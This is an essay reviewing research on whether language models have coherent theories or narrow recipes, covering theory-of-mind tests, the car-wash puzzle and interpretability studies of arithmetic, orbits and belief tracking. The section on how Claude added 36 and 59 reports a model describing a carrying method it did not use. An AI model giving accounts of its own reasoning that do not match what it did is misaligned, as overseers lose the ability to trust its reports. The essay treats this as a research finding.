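Altering one story tests one inference at a time. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tried to test theory of mind as a whole by covering every combination of beliefs and desires in a very small world.

The researchers had GPT-4o predict which of two containers a character named Jason would open in each of 243 stories. Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason has a belief about what each container holds, which may be wrong, and he likes at least one of the fruits. The stories cover every combination of nine pairs of beliefs, three sets of tastes and nine pairs of actual contents.

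The actual contents should make no difference, because Jason can't see them. He should cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he likes. That is true in 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and taste, so the recipe "he opens the nearer one" is right 85% of the time. A model that used beliefs, tastes and distance fit GPT-4o's predictions better than this recipe did. Muchovej and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o may have a coherent theory of what people do.

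They then moved the same choices to a film festival, with waiting in place of walking. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and the genres are action, romance or both. Each story about fruit has a counterpart about films, so a model with a general theory of choice should treat the two alike. But GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers also had it infer the character's beliefs and desires from the action. These inferences correlated at 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires.

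The two settings are not quite equivalent. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action in an action-romance film, so she might sensibly wait for a pure action film. A perfectly systematic reasoner who allowed for this would change 2 of the 27 answers and show a correlation of about 0.78 instead of 1. The difference between the settings weakens the result but probably doesn't explain a correlation as low as 0.48.

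The last test required only that GPT-4o be consistent. Suppose a character waits for the later film, which she thinks is a romance, and GPT-4o infers that she likes action films. That inference may be odd, but GPT-4o is still using the same theory for inference and prediction if it then predicts that someone with that belief and that taste would wait. GPT-4o often failed this test, with both fruit and films. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, which goes too far, because imperfect consistency is compatible with a partial connection.

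The tests were run in November 2024 on only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers expect other models to perform similarly but have not shown this, and a reasoning model might do much better. The method is more valuable than the result because it checks a model's answers against each other, so a model would get credit for a theory that differed from ours.

### Pairs of physical stories

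Studdiford and Lupyan modeled their problems on EWoK, a test that Anna Ivanova and colleagues published in 2024. Each item has two contexts and two continuations, and each continuation fits only one context. For example, an item could have the contexts "The glass fell on tile" and "The glass fell on carpet," with the continuations "It broke" and "It survived."

Researchers mainly score models by checking whether "breaks" is more probable after tile than after carpet, and whether "survives" is more probable after carpet than after tile. This controls for the fact that falling glasses usually break in stories. Even so, all 20 open models that Ivanova and colleagues tested did worse than people.

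A model can pass such a test and still give wrong answers. Suppose it gives "breaks" a probability of 95% after tile and 70% after carpet, with the rest going to "survives". It passes both comparisons, but if a user asks about the carpet, it will most likely say that the glass breaks. The carpet changes the probabilities but not which answer is more likely. This distinction matters a great deal for a puzzle that became popular in 2026.

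### Walk or drive

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Later that month, Wunderlich published *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* for Opper, a company that sells access to other companies' models. Five of the models answered "drive" in all ten runs, and 33 never did. The typical reason given for the wrong answer was that walking such a short distance saves fuel.

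In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Christopher Horrocks asked consumer chat services a similar question on May 3. He used a distance of 100 feet and ran each setting only once, so individual results could be flukes.

| Model | February, right out of 10 | May, single runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | right |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | not tested |
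| GPT-5 | 7 | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | right only with reasoning on |
| GPT-5.4 | not tested | wrong with reasoning on or off |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | right only with reasoning on |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | not tested | wrong in all three modes |

Newer models generally pass more often, but GPT-5.4 failed a question that the older GPT-5 usually got right. Reasoning before answering helped most of OpenAI's models but not Qwen3.6-Plus.

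People sometimes get this wrong too. Wunderlich reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose "drive" when they had to pick one of the two options. Some of the others may have answered carelessly or taken the question to be about exercise.

Some correct answers came with reasoning no better than that behind the wrong ones. The first answer from Perplexity's Sonar model was "drive", which was correct, but the reason given was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten later runs, the same argument led to the answer "walk".

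### Taking away the reason to drive

A model asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash can answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car must be there, or because it treats driving as the safer answer. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests which by removing the reason to drive. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk, so a model that still answers "drive" probably didn't base its original answer on the need to bring the car.

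Their main test, CORE-100, contains 100 everyday choices like this, each in two versions that differ by a word or two. For example, one edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. Human raters had to agree that the change reversed the better choice. A model's *selectivity* is *S* = *p*A − *p*R, where *p*A is how often it chooses the more demanding option when the hidden requirement applies, and *p*R is how often it does so when the requirement is gone. A model that always chooses "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, although it would get every ordinary car-wash question right.

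Li and colleagues tested ten models as they stood in July 2026. The table shows six of them and the human raters.

| | Requirement applies (*p*A) | Requirement removed (*p*R) | Selectivity (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
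| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in nearly a fifth of cases it applied one that wasn't there. Every model made this mistake more often than it missed a real requirement, so a test without the second version would have made all ten models look better than they are. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the same ratings determined which items went into the test.

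The best models still did well. The two versions in each pair differ so little that a rule about short distances or low prices would give the same answer to both and score close to zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the raters, which is hard to explain unless it usually takes account of what the errand requires.

The models failed most often when something had to be at the destination, as with the car wash. They chose correctly in 73% of these cases on average, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of requirement. On whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the average model said "drive" only 46% of the time. The general idea that a thing must be present to be worked on would cover tires as well as washing.

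Li and colleagues also varied the distance for seven open models. They measured the preference for walking as *s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive), which is positive when the model favors walking. The car has to be at the car wash whether the car wash is 10 meters or 10 kilometers away, so a model that relied on this fact should always favor driving. Six of the seven favored walking at short distances and switched to driving between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. Their curves of *s* against distance had nearly the same shape as those for a trip to a coffee shop, but were lower by a roughly constant amount. Needing the car made these models more likely to say "drive", but their preference still depended on the distance.

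The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favored driving at every distance. Li and colleagues attribute this to a weak preference for walking in general. Even for coffee 10 meters away, its score was only +0.9, and the car wash lowered its scores by about 2.5, enough to make them negative. They think it uses the same kind of computation as the other six models because its score also falls as the distance grows. But that fall is not strong evidence of a recipe. A long distance is a second reason to drive, so even someone who fully understood the problem might become more confident as the distance grew. The switch from walking to driving in the other six models is much better evidence.

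### Recipes, odd questions and slips

A single wrong answer about the car wash could be a slip, and the simplest way to check is to repeat the question. In February, Kimi K2.5 got it right five times out of ten, so any one of its answers reveals little. The 33 models that were wrong all ten times were making a consistent error.

A reasonable reading of an odd question could also explain some wrong answers, but not why the same models do so much worse when an object has to be at the destination. People rarely ask whether to walk or drive unless both are possible, so a helpful listener might suppose that the car is already at the car wash. But models that recommended walking usually talked about fuel and convenience, and didn't mention any such assumption. The human raters on CORE-100 also had no trouble with most of these questions.

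That leaves a recipe such as "walk if it is close", which fits the effect of distance well. A model can use this recipe and still have the relevant fact. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible requests, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 meters underwater, with numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but it spotted the problem and declined to go along with the request only 54.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. These rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected requests that a strong model had got wrong.

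GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but carried on with the task in 44% of cases, and noticed and avoided it in only 27%. When Wu and colleagues asked models about the same facts without the distracting task, the models could often supply the right one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models fail because of elicitation, not competence. The evidence does show that missing facts are not the main problem, but it doesn't follow that the models have systematic understanding. A person who knows that lighters don't work underwater normally won't plan to use one there. A collection of recipes could easily contain that fact without connecting it to the plan, as with the explicit-to-applied gap.

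### What a corrected answer shows

Better prompts can fix the car-wash answer. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0% to 85% by having it describe the situation and the task before answering. Giving it details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score to only 30%. Prompting the model to think about the goal apparently helped more than giving it facts about the car.

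This improvement didn't survive in a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% with the same instructions alone, but 0% and 30% when they were part of two longer sets of instructions. In the 30% condition, seven of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be there, but only two of those seven recommended driving. Four others recommended driving without mentioning it.

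Li and colleagues found that such fixes often just make a model more cautious. Of 12 combinations of prompt and model, only one reliably improved selectivity, and only slightly. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first barely changed its answers when there was a hidden requirement, and made it more likely to invent one when there wasn't. When the prompt told DeepSeek-R1 to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was missing, its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, though it still got nearly all the original questions right.

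New training is harder to evaluate because outsiders rarely know what changed. Horrocks found that DeepSeek-R1 failed his question in April and passed in May, after an update, but he doesn't claim to know why. He also notes that Claude's good results might come from training on the question itself, which thousands of people had discussed online by then.

Ullman foresaw this problem in 2023. He declined to publish a systematic set of altered stories because a model could train on them and learn to handle every listed variation without learning about minds. A correct answer about a clear bag is therefore weaker evidence now than it would have been before his paper. The same is true of the car wash question, since a model that had only learned "for a car wash, say drive" would answer the original correctly but would also tell someone to drive there when they only wanted a gift card.

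Unpublished cases that depend on the same fact are a better test. If a model has learned that a thing must be where people will work on it, it should say that a dog has to go to the vet for treatment but can stay at home when its owner only needs to pay the bill. It should also apply this to a bicycle that needs a new chain or a coat that needs a longer sleeve. CORE-100 came close to this standard in July because Li and colleagues fixed its scenarios before they tested any model on them. They have since released the scenarios, so high scores will be weaker evidence for models trained later.

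## What has been found inside the models

Altering a question can show which details a model's answers depend on, but two very different mechanisms may respond to the alterations in the same way. To find out which mechanism produces the answers, researchers have to examine and change the model's internal activity.

Much of this research concerns arithmetic and the orbits of planets, because people know the correct theory exactly in both cases. A few procedures always give the right answer to 226 − 68, and Newton's law of gravitation gives the force on a planet to any precision. A researcher can therefore tell when a model contains something other than the correct theory. This is harder with everyday questions. Nobody has a complete theory of what happens to dropped dishes, for example, so a researcher who found an odd rule about carpets inside a model couldn't tell whether it was a shortcut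 or a part of common sense. The drawback of studying arithmetic is that models may handle it very differently from stories.

### Many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four open models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3) add, subtract, multiply and divide. Its main example was the prompt "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B reads each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it gives the answer in a single step, without written working.

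Patching showed that a few attention heads carry the two numbers and the minus sign to the end of the prompt. *Neurons* in the later layers do most of the remaining computation. A neuron's activity is a single number, and a high value can raise the logits of particular next tokens. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. For example, one neuron activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. This raises the logit of 158, the right answer to 226 − 68, but also those of wrong answers such as 151 and 179. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range.

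Such rules can together produce an exact answer, even though each one also supports many wrong answers. In a simplified example, four rules apply to 226 − 68. One supports every number from 150 to 180, another every number from 140 to 165, a third every even number and a fourth every number ending in 8. If each rule adds one point to the numbers it supports, the correct answer, 158, gets four points and no other number gets more than three.

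To test whether the models relied on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums the rule covered fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and fell less on other sums. Removing neurons for many of the rules that applied to a sum reduced accuracy far more. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the researchers examined.

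"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the models it studied do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorized table. The sums that Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more applicable heuristics than the ones it got right, but those heuristics gave the correct number less support.

There is strong evidence that these neurons matter, but the description of what they do is less certain, because the researchers chose the types of rule themselves and counted a neuron as a match if the overlap was above 60%. These models also had little chance to learn the method that children use, since a model that processes 226 as one token doesn't receive its digits separately. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small network only on six-digit addition and worked out the algorithm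 it had learned. When they copied this network into a larger one and trained the larger one mostly on subtraction, it used the addition parts for both operations. In Llama3-8B, by contrast, about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation. Networks of this kind can evidently learn a reusable procedure for addition, but training on ordinary text may not produce one.

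### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a tidier arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. Single neurons often do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a substitute made of 30 million *features*, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to something a person can name. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then tested the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

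"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give the correct answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the features again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths as before, with no sign of carrying.

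Claude's explanation is correct arithmetic and gives the right answer, so a reader could not tell that Claude computed the sum in a different way. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, nearly all of which presumably mention carrying. It learns to do sums because training strengthens whatever makes the right number more probable. Nothing in training requires the explanation to match the method. The same could easily be true of explanations about a dropped glass.

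This is a single example in which Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so it doesn't show how often models misdescribe what they do. The unfaithful explanation also doesn't mean that Claude was bad at addition or used a crude trick. If the rough estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum, the last digit determines the answer, and the method is always correct.

Claude also used parts of this method in text that didn't present an arithmetic problem. The feature for "a 6 plus a 9" was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and similar ones had lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. A model can work out that year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "a 9 plus a 9", Claude's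 prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

The swap is good evidence of the common cause that Davies required. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 200 add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and a single feature seems to contribute to all of them, as well as to dates and times. Claude could also use a result as an intermediate step. When asked for (4 + 5) × 3, it computed 9 internally and used that to reach 27.

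Another experiment found two-step reasoning. Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The features suggested that it went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, rather than relying only on a memorized link between the two cities. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer became Sacramento. Claude also had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the two-step reasoning.

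Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They also acknowledge that the substitute network reproduces the original imperfectly and doesn't explain why attention heads attend to what they do. Their examples therefore show that such mechanisms exist in one model but don't show that they are typical.

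### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law behind them.

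A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, was trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions and no text. It had 109 million weights. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned by giving it new tasks with only a little training on each. If a network represents an orbit by the quantities in Newton's theory (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), it should easily learn other things that depend on them. It should also treat two orbits alike when those quantities are alike. But on 100 small artificial tasks, the network often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for very similar ones.

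The researchers also trained the network to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest badly.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the transformer on forces in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one formula, the force depended only on cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), so a planet's distance from the sun would make no difference. The same program recovered the correct law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the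 transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics rather than one law.

The network could predict orbits so well without the law because predicting the training data didn't require it. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so each planet kept going around the same ellipse. A network that continues the curve it has seen so far will be right about the next position, as Kepler was. Only questions about something other than position, such as force, can distinguish this from using Newton's theory.

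A program that searches for a formula will always return one, so the five odd formulas may mean that the network's predictions followed no simple law, not that it applied five different laws. The comparison was also somewhat unfair, because predicting the force requires the planet's mass, which a network has little chance of learning from the paths alone. A heavier planet is pulled harder but is also harder to move, so its mass has almost no effect on its path. This doesn't fully explain the result, though, because three of the five formulas leave out distance, which is in the data.

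### When a network does find the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighboring intervals are no more related than any other two. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned which intervals lie next to each other, so a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points. Without an accurate measure of distance, the network could not compute a force that depends on it.

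Researchers used ordinary numbers instead of tokens and added small errors to the positions during training, so that the network learned to handle its own errors. With these changes, it represented the orbits as ellipses, as Kepler did. To get it to represent forces, they also had to limit how many earlier positions it could use.

Newton's theory explains why this helps. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

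r(next) ≈ 2 × r(now) − r(previous) + a × Δt²,

where a is the acceleration caused by the sun. The network needs only two positions and the acceleration. Take a circular orbit in units where the planet is at distance 1 and its acceleration is also 1. If the planet is now at (1, 0), was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago and Δt is 0.2, the formula puts it next at (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse to it instead, and has no need of the acceleration.

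Liu and colleagues therefore show that a transformer can learn a law like Newton's from predicting positions. But they succeeded by building in the assumption, true of physics, that the future depends only on the immediate past. Language models have the opposite design, since they work with tokens and use a very long stretch of earlier text. However, unlike the orbit network's data, their training text includes many statements of Newton's law. Neither result directly shows what a language model has learned about gravity.

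The Keplerian network is also hard to classify as having either a theory or a recipe. An ellipse summarizes a whole orbit in a few numbers, and the same description works for every planet. That is systematic understanding of where planets go, even though it doesn't explain the forces that move them.

### Keeping track of who believes what

The best evidence of structure in a large language model comes from testing models on stories about what people know. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied two Llama models, with 70 billion and 405 billion weights, and a smaller Qwen model. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

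To answer, the model has to keep the right person, container and drink together. Prakash and colleagues propose that it does this using markers for order, roughly "first" and "second":

1. While reading the story, the model marks Bob, the bottle and beer as first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee as second.
2. It copies the markers for each person and container to the position of the drink that goes with them.
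3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model looks back for the drink that carries their markers, and retrieves the marker "second drink".
4. It then looks back again to find which word has that marker, and answers "coffee".

They call each of these retrievals a *lookback*. It works like a coat check, where an attendant uses a numbered ticket to find a coat without remembering whose it is.

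The researchers tested this proposal with patching. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is the first drink instead of the second. They copied activity from the end of this prompt into the run on the original story. When they copied it from the last layers, the model answered "tea", as expected. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52 of the 70-billion-weight model, the answer became "beer". Beer is the wrong answer to both stories, but it is the first drink in the original one, so the copied activity must have represented something like "the first drink" and not any particular word. A rule linking Carla with coffee, or cups with tea, could not produce this result.

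Some stories also state whether one person can see what the other does. Changing the model's internal activity for that sentence from "cannot observe" to "can observe" changed its answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Prakash and colleagues think the model uses another marker to look up what the observed person did, though stories with only two people aren't enough to determine exactly what it retrieves.

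This single mechanism works for any names and drinks, which is much closer to Evans's word-by-word theory than to his list of sentences. But nobody in stories like the one about Bob and Carla has a false belief. Each person is right about their own drink and either knows or doesn't know about the other's. The stories also state explicitly who can see whom, and the instructions tell the model to answer "unknown" when someone is unaware. The model therefore doesn't have to work out what someone has seen or predict what she will do, as models had to with Mary and the chips. Prakash and colleagues tested only stories that the models got right. They found the same mechanism in BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs.

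### Minds and implied meanings

A model with a connected understanding of minds should use it for more than answering questions about beliefs. A woman who tells her guest "it's getting late" may mean that he should leave, and working this out seems to require some idea of what she wants. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of language models that are used both for reasoning about beliefs and for this kind of understanding, which linguists call *pragmatic*.

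Across 48 open models, those that scored higher on 22 sets of questions about minds also tended to score higher on 16 sets about implied meaning, with a correlation of 0.68. Scores on the questions about minds predicted scores on implied meaning better than a measure of general language ability did.

Correlations like this can arise because some models are better at everything, so the researchers went on to disable parts of 20 models. Using a method from brain research, they looked for the relevant units by comparing a model's activity on stories about someone's outdated belief with its activity on similar stories about an outdated object, such as an old bus schedule. Both kinds of story involve false information, but only the first involves a mind. They then zeroed out the units that responded most differently, which made up no more than 1% of the total.

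Removing the units that distinguished between the stories lowered scores on questions about minds and on questions about implied meaning (pragmatics) more than removing the same number of units that didn't. General language scores didn't clearly fall, but the researchers could not confirm their prediction that pragmatic scores would fall by more than general language scores. Removing units found using stories about what speakers intend, which are the stories closest to pragmatics, didn't have the expected effect either.

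Removing the units that mattered for questions about minds also impaired *entity tracking*, the ability to follow what is where after a series of changes. The shared units may therefore have little to do with minds. Both kinds of question require a model to remember who did and said what, and the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues describe could do this for people, boxes or anything else. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. The evidence makes entirely separate rules for the two abilities less likely, but doesn't establish that these models have a theory of minds that serves both.

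### Degrees of understanding, side by side

Findings like these need not conflict if a model can do different things in different ways. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model can contain many kinds of mechanism at once, from memorized phrases to general principles. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three degrees of understanding.

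*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to the bridge's name, descriptions of it in several languages and pictures of it. When Anthropic's researchers raised the feature's activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

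*State-of-the-world understanding* connects things as they happen to be related, such as the bridge and San Francisco, and keeps track of changes. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each move can flip several of the opponent's discs, so you often can't tell the state of a square from the last move made there. Although the model was never shown a board, researchers could read the state of every square from its internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a flipped disc, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

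*Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule. One example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network first memorized its training examples and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

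Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles. To add 55 and 71, it turns 55 steps around a 113-step clock, then 71 more, and scores each possible answer c by cos(2π × k × (55 + 71 − c) / 113), where k is the speed at which the clock turns. The correct answer, 13, scores 1, but with k = 1 the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. The network therefore adds up the scores from five clocks with different speeds. With just two clocks, k = 1 and k = 20, 13 scores 2 in total, 14 scores only 1.44, and the best wrong answers, 7 and 19, score 1.87.

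The researchers tested this method by removing either the parts that computed angles or everything else. They found that the network began to build the general method while it still relied on memorized examples, and that this memory faded later. This happened only when training also penalized large weights, which discourages storing thousands of separate answers.

According to Beckmann and Queloz, the higher kinds of understanding don't replace the simpler mechanisms. Othello-GPT relied less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because a simpler rule is enough when few squares are left. Claude reached the answer "Austin" both by way of Texas and by a direct shortcut. They think using several mechanisms at once differs from human thought, though people may do something similar when they switch between answering from habit and working things out.

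Their account fits the evidence better than a single verdict on language models would. It also means that claims about what a model understands are harder to use, because the same model may answer the next question with a simpler heuristic. The clearest case of a network learning a principle comes from one that did only one kind of sum. General models have far more to learn, and training may rarely push them hard enough to replace their heuristics for any one subject with a principle.

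### From a mechanism to a verdict

Even a complete list of a model's rules, each of them narrow, would not be enough to conclude that the model lacked a theory. A child who adds in columns has memorized that 6 and 9 make 15, along with the other sums of single digits, and her method is general because of the way she combines those facts. Claude's rule about 6 and 9 is just as narrow, but it combines with a rough estimate and works in many contexts, and altering it changes all the related answers.

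The rules in Llama3-8B seem less connected. They overlap so much that removing one type leaves most of the answers it supported intact, and the model still gets some sums wrong. If the answers depended on one another, losing a rule should cause more consistent errors. But a system with several good methods would also keep working after losing one. Removing neurons shows how redundant the rules are, but not quite how connected the knowledge is. A more direct test is to change a rule and trace the effects, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the journal citation.

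A similar problem arises when researchers use a *probe* to read information from a model's activity. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from the numbers inside the model, such as whether a square on the Othello board is black. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may never use it. The probe can also supply some of the structure itself. Li and colleagues found a faint image of the board when they trained probes on scrambled move data that hadn't passed through the model.

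Changing the activity and watching the output addresses much of this worry, and both Othello-GPT and the story about Carla's coffee pass that test. But a model may use a representation for one purpose and not for another. Vafa and colleagues trained their own networks on Othello, including a transformer, and then taught them new tasks that depended on the board. Their transformer was no better at giving the same answer for identical boards than one that had never been trained on the game, scoring 0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Networks they trained to reconstruct the board often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Like Evans's rat, the networks seem to have learned little beyond what they needed to choose a legal move.

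Researchers have so far found less evidence of how models answer everyday questions. The content-sensitive heads that Studdiford and Lupyan identified don't show what rule a model follows. A stronger test would start from the model's explanation. If a model explains that a glass survived because of the time it took to stop, researchers could look for activity that corresponds to stopping time, change that activity while the model processes the story about the glass, and see whether the answer changes. They could then make the same change while the model processes a question about a bicycle helmet.

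## What a stated explanation shows about competence

To change a quantity such as stopping time inside a model, researchers need access to its internals and some idea of where to look. In most tests, examiners see only the model's words. Strictly, the grade an examiner gives an explanation measures *performance*, which is what the system does on a particular occasion or test, but the examiner treats it as a measure of *competence*, which is what the system is able to do.

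A grade for an explanation can overstate or understate a model's competence. The model may repeat a good explanation that it can't use, as the potemkin results show, or it may do something well but describe it badly, like Dennett's baker with his theory about the moon.

### Ninety explained, sixty used

Suppose a model is tested on 100 concepts and explains 90 correctly but uses only 60 correctly. It then fails to use between 30 and 40 of the concepts it explains correctly. Subtracting one score from the other gives only the minimum, 30. The exact number depends on how many concepts the model got right on both tests, which the scores don't show. That overlap is at most 60, the number it used correctly, and at least 50, since 90 + 60 − 100 = 50.

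| Explained and used | Explained, not used | Used, not explained | Neither | Failures among the explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 33% |
| 54 | 36 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 44% |

The failure rate among the explained concepts ranges only from 33% to 44%, but the link between explanation and use differs greatly across this range. If the model explains and uses 60 concepts correctly, it can use two-thirds of the concepts it explains and none of the others, so a correct explanation is good evidence that it can use a concept. If the number is 54, it can use 60% of the concepts whether or not it explains them, so a correct explanation is no evidence of use. If the number is 50, it can use all ten concepts that it explains badly but only 56% of the rest, so a bad explanation is the better sign that it can use a concept. Telling these cases apart requires checking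 both explanation and use for each concept.

Pairing the two answers for each story matters less for estimating the failure rate when nearly all the explicit answers are right. In the stories about people like Mary and her moldy chips, GPT-5 correctly said what the person knew 98.5% of the time and correctly predicted the person's behavior 64.4% of the time. When it correctly said what the person knew, it therefore failed to predict the behavior between 35% and 36% of the time, regardless of how the errors overlap. But it was wrong about what the person knew in only about 17 of the 1,147 stories, too few to determine whether it can use information it can't state.

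### Asking a model about a sentence

English speakers notice that "every child have studied" is wrong, though many couldn't state the rule, so a test that asked only for the rule would miss what they know. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, looked for a similar gap in models. A researcher can test whether a model predicts a plural verb after "The keys to the cabinet" by comparing the probabilities it gives to "are" and "is" as the next word, or by quoting the phrase and asking the model which word is most likely to come next. If the model could report its own predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same result.

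Hu and Levy tested three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In one task, the models had to prefer "arrow" to "interview" as the last word of "The archer released the". In another, they had to prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. With few exceptions, the models scored as well or better when Hu and Levy measured the probabilities they gave to words and sentences than when they were asked for a judgment. On questions about grammar, the models did better when they saw both sentences together than when they saw one at a time. Their answers also matched the probabilities less closely as the questions became less like word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's wrong answer about a sentence doesn't prove that it lacks knowledge of the grammar.

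Roni Katzir argued that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't apply to language models. Katzir's reason was that people can recover from a slip if they have more time, but more time doesn't help a language model, so its errors directly reflect its competence. Hu and Levy suggest that the distinction does apply, treating the probabilities a model assigns as its competence and its answers to questions as its performance.

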